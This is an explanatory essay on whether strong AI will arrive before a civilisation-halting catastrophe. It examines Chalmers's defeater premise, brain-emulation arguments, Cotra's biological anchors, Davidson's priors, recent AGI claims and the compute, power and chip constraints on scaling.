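# Will strong AI be built before humanity is severely incapacitated? The claim and the forecasts behind it

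## What exactly is claimed, and what would make it false?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that does nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Much writing about the long-term future assumes that someone will eventually build it unless a disaster, a deliberate decision or a technical barrier prevents it. The assumption dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that he expected by 2000. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have since defended versions of it with arguments about the brain, trends in computing power and surveys of experts.

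Severe incapacitation means damage to civilisation large enough to stop advanced AI research for decades or for good. A large nuclear war might cause it. Whether strong AI comes first depends on how fast the research moves and how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

In an older sense, which comes from the philosopher John Searle, "strong AI" means a machine that really has a mind. That is a separate question, because a machine that does the work would change the world even if it understood nothing.

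### Chalmers's premise and its defeaters

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers gives the best-known statement of the premise in *The Singularity* (2010): there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The premise is the first step in a longer argument about superintelligence, but it can be true even if the rest of that argument fails.

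Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, which he calls conservative compared with the decades that many enthusiasts had in mind. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, partly because he thought the bottleneck was software rather than hardware, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers gives disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples. The definition is based on the idea that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Motivational defeaters include loss of interest and a decision that AI would be a bad thing to build. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances,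 such as a war that sets technology back. Chalmers admits that resource shortages fall somewhere between a situational defeater and a plain lack of capacity. He thinks this ambiguity is harmless for his purposes, but it matters to anyone testing the premise. If AI turned out to need more electricity than the world could ever supply, readers could disagree about whether the premise was false or circumstances had been unfavourable.

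Chalmers's premise would be false if people continued to want AI, stayed at peace and funded the research for several centuries, but still failed to build it. A nuclear war or a worldwide ban would not refute it, because both are defeaters and the premise concerns only a world without them. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as whatever stops AI, since the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. The premise is a real claim about what humans are able to do, though a narrower one than "AI is coming".

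Chalmers accepts that his claim is narrow. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that humanity may well destroy itself first, by disease, environmental damage or weapons, Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not" in *The Singularity: A Reply* and said that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion. Anyone who wants to forecast without qualification that strong AI will be built also has to estimate how likely the defeaters are.

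### The emulation argument

The main reason Chalmers gives for believing in the capacity starts from the brain. To emulate a system, in his usage, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of its behaviour. The argument then runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
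4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to them. Every organ besides the brain seems to fit that description. The support for step 2 is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and a close enough simulation of everything going on in a brain is an emulation of it. Step 3 is close to a definition, because an emulation that behaves as a human does has human-level intelligence in the behavioural sense. The conclusion relies on the definition of a defeater, which implies that, without one, people with the capacity, motive and opportunity will use the capacity.

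J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal human mathematicians. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and Lucas thought human mathematicians can see that such statements are true. Roger Penrose has argued that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies to all of them that AI need not be a conventional computer program. If the brain depends on unusual physics, or on networks of simple units with no explicit rules, engineers can try to build artificial systems that use the same thing.

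The reply has held up well against Dreyfus, since today's leading systems are neural networks and not collections of symbolic rules. Using it against Penrose weakens the case for step 2, which got much of its plausibility from the idea that computers can simulate physics. If the relevant physics is not computable, step 2 loses that support, and somebody would have to learn to build a new kind of device, with no way to predict how long that would take. AI would remain possible, but "within centuries" would be much harder to defend.

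Searle objected that an emulated brain might do everything a person does and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument here doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because he defines intelligence by behaviour alone. The objection he takes most seriously is a strong form of dualism, in which something non-physical steers the brain in a way that no artefact could copy. He sees little evidence for it but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

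The literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised a more practical worry, that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long. Chalmers's generous time limit helps answer this. He allows the present century for simulating individual cells, their connections and their plasticity, another for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He says that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" are not science. Because they allow so much time, the premise is hard to refute by pointing to the failings of any current system, and it is nearly useless for planning.

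Chalmers originally gave a second argument, from evolution. A blind process produced human intelligence, so people working with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, on a handful of planets, anyone who asks how easily it arises will be living on one of them. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that intelligence is easy to produce. In response, Chalmers gave the evolution argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

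The emulation argument describes a fallback, and AI could arrive by another route. If every other method failed, copying the one known example, the human brain, ought to succeed in the end. Chalmers listed machine learning among the other routes, and the industry has taken that one.

### Versions with a number or a date

Brian Tomasik made a similar claim in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He thought it perhaps 75% likely that humans would produce at least human-level AI within about 300 years, conditional on no major disasters such as a sustained collapse of the world economy, global nuclear war or a large war fought with nanotechnology. His estimate also leaves out anthropic considerations, which are inferences from the fact that we exist as observers at this particular time.

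Tomasik's condition is weaker than Chalmers's because it rules out disasters but not the possibility that people lose interest or agree to stop. Those outcomes presumably fall within the remaining 25%, along with technical failure. The 75% is therefore not an estimate of Chalmers's premise, which should have a higher probability given the same beliefs.

The premise can also include a deadline, such as that by 2100 humanity will be capable of building AI powerful enough to take control of the future away from humans permanently. "Capable" here means that such AI will be built if the main companies and states put in enough effort and nobody does enough to stop them. That people will make this effort is a separate premise, based on commercial and military incentives and on the number of actors who could eventually build such AI.

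Under this wording, by contrast, a nuclear war that halted technical progress would make the claim false, because humanity would lack the capacity in 2100. Anyone who holds this version has to either lower their confidence to account for the chance of such a disruption or make the claim conditional on there being none. This wording also changes which systems count, since one could be dangerous enough to qualify without matching people at nearly all cognitive work.

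### Eventually, by a given year, or before a catastrophe

People often run together three claims about the actual future, and Chalmers's premise is a fourth.

| Claim | What would make it false | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can build AI within centuries, absent defeaters (Chalmers) | People try for centuries in good conditions and fail | Arguments about brains, physics and computation |
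| Strong AI arrives eventually | Nobody ever builds it, for any reason | The same arguments, plus the chance of a permanent collapse or a permanent halt |
| Strong AI arrives by a given year | The year passes without it | Trends in computing power, measured progress, forecasters' track records |
| Strong AI arrives before severe incapacitation | A catastrophe stops the research first, or strong AI never comes at all | The likely date of AI together with the yearly risk of catastrophe |

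The claim that strong AI will be built by 2100 and the claim that it will be built before a catastrophe each imply that it will be built eventually, but the reverse is not true. The first two claims do not imply each other either. A war in 2035 might stop research for thirty years, and strong AI might still be built by 2095, after the catastrophe. If no catastrophe came first, strong AI built in 2200 would satisfy the claim about catastrophe but not the one about 2100.

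Evidence for a claim about one timescale is also hard to apply to another. The emulation argument, if sound, is a good reason to expect AI at some point, but no reason to expect it in the 2030s. A steep trend in computing power can support a near date, but if the trend flattens next year, only the case for the near date weakens. Chalmers made this point to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that existing AI was a long way from human level. Chalmers replied that this distance may cast doubt on claims about years or perhaps decades, but does little against a claim about centuries. Advocates less often notice the converse, that impressive systems today do not show that civilisation will stay intact until the work is finished. Assessing that requires studying wars and pandemics.

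A forecaster's median is the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2047, for example, leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later or never. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. For example, "probably by 2100, if no world war interrupts research" doesn't cover the case where a world war does interrupt research. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year gives a chance of just under 40% over fifty years (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395).

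A single long-range probability leaves the median and the yearly hazard largely open. Tomasik's estimate is 75% within 300 years. If the hazard were constant, a 25% chance that strong AI is still unbuilt after 300 years would imply a 50% chance after 150, which puts the median near 2164 and the hazard at a little under 0.5% a year. But there is little reason to think the hazard is constant. It should rise as the field gains money and people, and fall if the field gets stuck. Someone whose median was 2050 or 2250 could therefore give the same 75%.

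### What has to arrive

A date is also of little use unless the reader knows what it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight targets that appear in forecasts or in industry talk, a few of which are the most important.

In large surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey used the same term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is easier to achieve, so HLMI forecasts from different surveys may not be comparable. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could take over every occupation completely. In the most recent survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median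 forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although one might expect the two to coincide because jobs are made of tasks.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect. It is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, however it works. A collection of narrow systems might qualify even if none of them resembled a general mind. A machine that could do all human cognitive work but was never used outside the laboratory would be strong AI but not transformative AI.

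That last case is one reason Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, widespread products use it, and society begins to change measurably. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

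AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the most popular of these terms and the least settled. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system trained on a wide enough range of work could meet OpenAI's definition and still learn new things more slowly than a child. OpenAI's "most" is also easier to meet than the "nearly all" in the definition of strong AI.

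### Has it already happened?

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He added that he thought "we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. If they are right about anything close to strong AI, then it has been built before humanity was severely incapacitated, and the claim is already true.

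The claims are hard to assess because neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The society, which runs the main AGI research conference, adds that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI itself made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

Much of the excitement came from one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in small game-like environments it has never seen. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores. Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Under this harness, every company's model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves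 the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

That is a strong result on ARC Prize's own measure of efficient learning, and the organisation had expected people to remain more efficient learners than machines. It still wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the test environments are deterministic and closed, with fixed goals, while the world is neither deterministic nor closed. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

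Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, answered Huang with a list of ten varied tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. His list is one of many proposals and has no more official standing than Huang's opinion.

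If the standard is nearly all human cognitive work, the published evidence falls short. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores do not convert neatly into a share of human work, and they may rise quickly, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can already do nearly all of it. The heads of the leading laboratories also do not agree that AGI has already been reached. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

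## How can growth in computing power be turned into a date?

Forecasters who want to name a year, not just "within centuries", usually start from computing power because it is one of the few inputs to AI they can count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The usual estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

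A forecaster estimates how much computation strong AI would need and projects how much a leading developer will be able to afford each year. The forecast date is the first year in which the developer can afford the required amount. Most of the argument over such forecasts has been about how much computation is needed, but the error that most hurt the accuracy of the best-known forecast was in projecting how much developers could afford.

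### From Moravec to Kurzweil

Early forecasters estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, because engineers knew roughly how to program what it does. He judged that detecting edges and motion as well as a retina does would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching all of it would take about 10^14 instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

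Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound the same year. For an upper bound, he multiplied the number of synapses by how often they carry signals and how much information each signal holds, and got about 10^17 operations per second. If computers kept improving at their usual pace, the fastest would pass the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* used 10^16, and Chalmers cites it for the prediction of human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers also lists Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 extrapolated hardware trends to a singularity by 2021.

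The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005 and reached about 10^17 in 2016, both within Bostrom's ranges. Strong AI did not arrive with them, because the brain estimates covered only the speed needed to run a mind, and no one in 2005 had a program that would run one on a fast enough machine.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" addressed this gap by estimating the computation needed to train a system, since developers now produce their programs by training them. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation, called the report the most informative forecast of transformative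 AI he knew of.

Cotra asked in which year some project could afford to train a "transformative model" with methods like those of 2020. By this she meant a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. The model would arrive somewhat later than that, because the project would still have to complete the training run.

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" one. The question has no single answer, because the training could be one childhood or the whole of evolution. She used six answers and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, gives these figures:

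| Anchor | What the training is assumed to match | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with brain-like processing power and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
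| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The evolution figure of 10^41 operations is based on the assumptions that about 10^21 ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Spread over about 600 million years, the total is a few thousand operations per second for each animal. Evolution was a blind search, so an engineer might need far fewer operations.

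Cotra's first estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27, which she thought was too low. Human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The estimate also implied a good chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing program, would be transformative, and AlphaStar plainly wasn't.

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that the model does about as much processing as a brain does in the time a person takes to absorb the same information, and that it has as many parameters as a network doing that much processing would normally have. Cotra then worked out how many examples the model must learn from, using observed relationships between a network's size and the data it needs.

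The length of each example depends on the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a research project. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and the computation required rises in proportion. She regarded the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

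Her affordability estimate combined three trends:

- The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years. Depending on the anchor, she capped the total gain at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would climb quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She took the ceiling from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

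Putting all this together gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near term, because it left out bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low for the long term, because researchers would probably find other routes. The model also left out wars, disasters and other outside events that might stop research, so the 78% is conditional on no such event stopping it.

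In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that she had originally required a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, and now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon produce the rest. She also found the short-horizon anchor more plausible because programming gives quick feedback. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already seemed much too conservative.

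### What a growth rate implies

If the amount of compute grows by a fixed factor each year, the waiting time is

years = log(compute needed ÷ compute now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If strong AI needs 10^30 FLOP, it needs 50,000 times as much. Training compute growing 5x a year from GPT-4's level would reach that amount in about 6.7 years, in late 2029. At 2x a year, it would take about 15.6 years, until late 2038.

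The faster rate is closer to recent history. Going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 implies growth of about 4.5x a year, and *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a 2025 revision of a later forecasting model, cites Epoch AI's broader estimate of 4–5x. According to the post, spending was growing about 2.5x a year and hardware was getting 35–60% more cost-effective.

Nobody knows that the requirement is 10^30, and Cotra's central estimates alone span thirteen orders of magnitude. Applying the same formula to some of them, again starting from GPT-4 and leaving out better algorithms, gives a wide range of dates:

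| Compute needed (FLOP) | Year reached at 5x a year | Year reached at 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 2027 | 2032 |
| 10^32 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 3 × 10^34 | 2036 | 2053 |
| 10^37 | 2040 | 2062 |
| 10^41 | 2045 | 2075 |

Each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by 1.4 years if computing power grows 5x a year, and by 3.3 years if it grows 2x a year. The date therefore depends less on the requirement when growth is fast. If the estimated requirement is wrong by a factor of a million, the date moves by less than nine years at 5x a year, but by about 20 years at 2x. These dates hold only if the growth continues, and the later rows of the table assume budgets that no company or country could pay at present prices. If growth stops before computing power reaches the requirement, the calculation gives no date.

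### Is software the bottleneck?

A hardware forecast can fail even if the hardware arrives, as happened in 2005 and 2016. Chalmers thought in 2010 that hardware extrapolation was a poor guide to the date, because developers would first have to find the right algorithms and no one had come close. He cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as a fellow sceptic of hardware extrapolation and of timescales of decades in general. Yudkowsky came to agree that hardware was a poor guide and marked his 1996 article obsolete.

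Scaling laws are the main reason many researchers now give this objection less weight. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, changes with more parameters, data and computation. The loss fell smoothly, following a power law, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%. A developer can therefore expect a bigger training run to produce a better model without any new idea.

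History also gives the reply some support. Epoch AI points out that many successful deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* goes further, treating compute as the fundamental driver of progress and new algorithms and data as important mainly because they let researchers use more compute.

On this view, Chalmers was wrong about how far away the algorithms were. Today's models are neural networks trained by gradually reducing their errors, and such networks already existed in 2010. But the transformer, the design that language models use, dates only from 2017, so some of the software did still have to be invented. Scaling laws also don't give the amount of computation the forecast needs, because they relate computation to prediction error, and no one knows what level of error corresponds to doing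 nearly all human cognitive work.

A second reply is that researchers can measure how quickly algorithms improve. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained leading image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, which had set the standard in 2012. The 2019 program needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. *Takeoff Speeds Update* uses more recent estimates from Epoch AI, which put the efficiency gain for AI models at about 3x a year, a halving time of under eight months.

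Forecasters combine the two kinds of growth into "effective compute". If developers use four times as many operations as the year before, and each operation achieves three times as much, effective compute has grown twelvefold. Forecasters who include software in this way concede much of Chalmers's point, because software then accounts for a large share of the growth. Steady efficiency gains on tasks that machines can already do are also only indirect evidence about tasks that no machine can do yet. If strong AI needs an idea that nobody has had, forecasters can't use the 3x efficiency trend to predict when it will arrive.

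Yudkowsky made a related objection to Cotra in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thought the brain's computing power was a poor guide to how much an AI system would need, because the two use computation in different ways and because the requirement also depends on how much the builders know. He also expected progress to come from unpredictable changes of paradigm rather than steady improvement, according to *Bio Anchors*, an archived version of a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

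Yudkowsky concluded from these arguments that AI would come sooner than Cotra expected, a stronger claim than that the date was uncertain. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, people had thirty years to find better ones, and he expected them to succeed. Chalmers, by contrast, used the missing algorithms as a reason to expect a longer wait.

### Which inputs proved wrong?

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares measurements from Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on hers. Both had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Neither had allowed for companies running each training job for longer, which also increased the total computation used. Their worst error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to be about 30% a year when it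 was about 200%.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on that input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on the AlexNet result, then assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers cannot directly optimise a task that no system can do yet. Later work suggested that she should have adjusted in the other direction. Efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra's starting figure for computation per dollar was also too low. In 2022 she calculated that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

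All these errors made the forecast too late. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute was expected to grow 3.6x a year and actually grew 10.7x. *Takeoff Speeds Update* gives 2.5x and about 12x. The expected rates differ a good deal, and Cotra's stated assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply out to between 2.3x and 2.6x, closer to the 2.5x figure. The actual rates agree better, but both come from Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm each other.

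In a rough calculation, raising the growth rate of effective compute from 2.5x to 12x a year moves the date for the same biological anchor from 2048 to 2030. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the one with the most weight, is about eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Starting in 2020, effective compute would cover that distance in about 28 years at the slower rate and about ten at the faster one. Cotra capped the gain from algorithms at a thousandfold for this anchor, but keeping the cap delays the 2030 date only to about 2033 if physical compute keeps growing at 4x a year.

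Cotra's spending forecast may now need correcting in the same direction. Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025 to a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending is growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. These figures are hard to reconcile with a slowdown, though they cover all the companies' computing, including answering customers, and so don't show how fast the largest single training run is growing.

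Two earlier critics had seen the weakness. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two inputs. He was mainly thinking of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but he also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

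Alexander concludes that the method was sound but that one bad input made its forecast wrong. He adds that the odd anchors at the two extremes cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the date.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this defence. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But a single guess with no connection to reality ruins the whole product, and averaging it with others from the same source doesn't repair it. The post takes the nematodes as a sign that the anchors had no connection to reality, since the computing done by individual worms has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. If so, the middle of the range can't be trusted just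 because the extremes cancel.

The post also credits Yudkowsky with anticipating the move to test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on a question before it answers. This became a major source of progress in 2024, outside the training budget that Cotra was tracking. GPT-5 appears to have used only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The GPT-5 figure should be treated with some caution because the post takes it from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's estimates. Alexander thinks the move to test-time compute was a real change, but too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter on the post adds that letting a model work longer soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

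Both sides are judging the forecast too early, because nobody has yet trained a transformative model and so nobody knows how much computation it takes. When Alexander says that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, he is comparing Cotra's forecast with what informed people now expect, and they could also be wrong. The measurements show that effective compute grew several times faster each year than she assumed, but they don't show whether 10^34 FLOP is too much, too little or about right for training such a model.

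*Takeoff Speeds Update* calculates a new date by putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson's main addition to Cotra's method was feedback, in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up the rest. His original model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. The new growth rates alone bring that forward to late 2034. The post also assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the estimated requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. With both changes, the model predicts late 2028. The post then allows for slower growth in spending and estimates about 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

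The second change is much less well supported than the first. The 2.5% figure reduces the requirement by a factor of 5,000, but the post admits that it is hard to ground in data. Other models no longer rely on comparisons with the brain. AI Futures Project now estimates the compute needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models as a group now centre on the 2030s, but warn that they have had little independent testing.

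### A forecast without a compute requirement

In 2021 Davidson, who was also at Open Philanthropy, tried a method that doesn't require an estimate of what the brain does. His *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimates when someone should expect AGI if they know only when people began trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020.

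The traditional answer to this kind of question is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures in a row. But the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is absurd for the first year of AI research. Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability p, so the chance after n failures becomes 1/(1/p + n). He chose p by looking at how often ambitious research programmes and major technologies have succeeded, and thought values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 were reasonable.

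Each year since 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, counts as one attempt. If p, the chance of success on the first attempt, is 1 in 300, then after 64 failures the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, and the chance of success at some point from 2021 to 2036 is about 4%. The chance by 2036 is about 9% if p is 1 in 100, and about 1.5% if p is 1 in 1,000.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because AI research uses far more people and computers now than it did in 1956. Davidson therefore also counted each fixed percentage increase in research effort or computation as an attempt, which gives more weight to recent years. His central estimate rose to about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and to about 20% by 2100.

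This is far below Cotra's 78% by 2100, mainly because Davidson deliberately ignored most of the evidence she used. His method takes no account of how close AI seems to be, whether judged by the brain, scaling laws or what current systems can do. It is most useful as a starting point for someone who distrusts those arguments, and even that person should give AGI this century a probability of roughly one in five. If the years since 2020 count as six more failures, the yearly chance in the simple version falls only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and progress short of AGI would not raise it.

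## Can the growth continue, and would more of it be enough?

Forecasts based on computing power assume that developers can keep enlarging their training runs until the runs are big enough to produce strong AI. Electricity, chips, data or money could run short first. The growth could also continue without producing strong AI, if today's methods lack something that more computation doesn't supply.

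### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether training compute can keep growing at about 4x a year. It considers four constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall", a speed limit set by unavoidable delays within a training run. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

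Such a run would use 20 times as much computation as Cotra's lifetime anchor but far less than her medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year from 2023 to 2030, the run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, or about one-seventieth of the medium-horizon anchor. To reach that anchor, growth would have to continue for a year or two beyond the period Epoch AI studied.

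Power looks like the tightest of the physical limits. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimate that the largest single training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the baseline for all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported an earlier Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected companies to find the chips and the money but thought they might not find the power.

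Large sites also take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for a cluster of that size. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. The longer a project takes, the earlier a company has to commit its money, often before it knows what the previous generation of models will earn. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow as a result. The slowdown had not shown up by June 2026, when Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year.

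Chip production is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its findings, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only while the leading developers' share of that supply rises. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their share can still grow. If their use grew 4x a year and the supply 2.5x, their share would rise by a factor of 1.6 a year and reach 100% after roughly two and a half to three and a half years, in 2028 or 2029. In practice they would hit the limit sooner, because other companies want chips too. Epoch AI also finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, which gives developers a reason to use chips for serving customers instead of for training.

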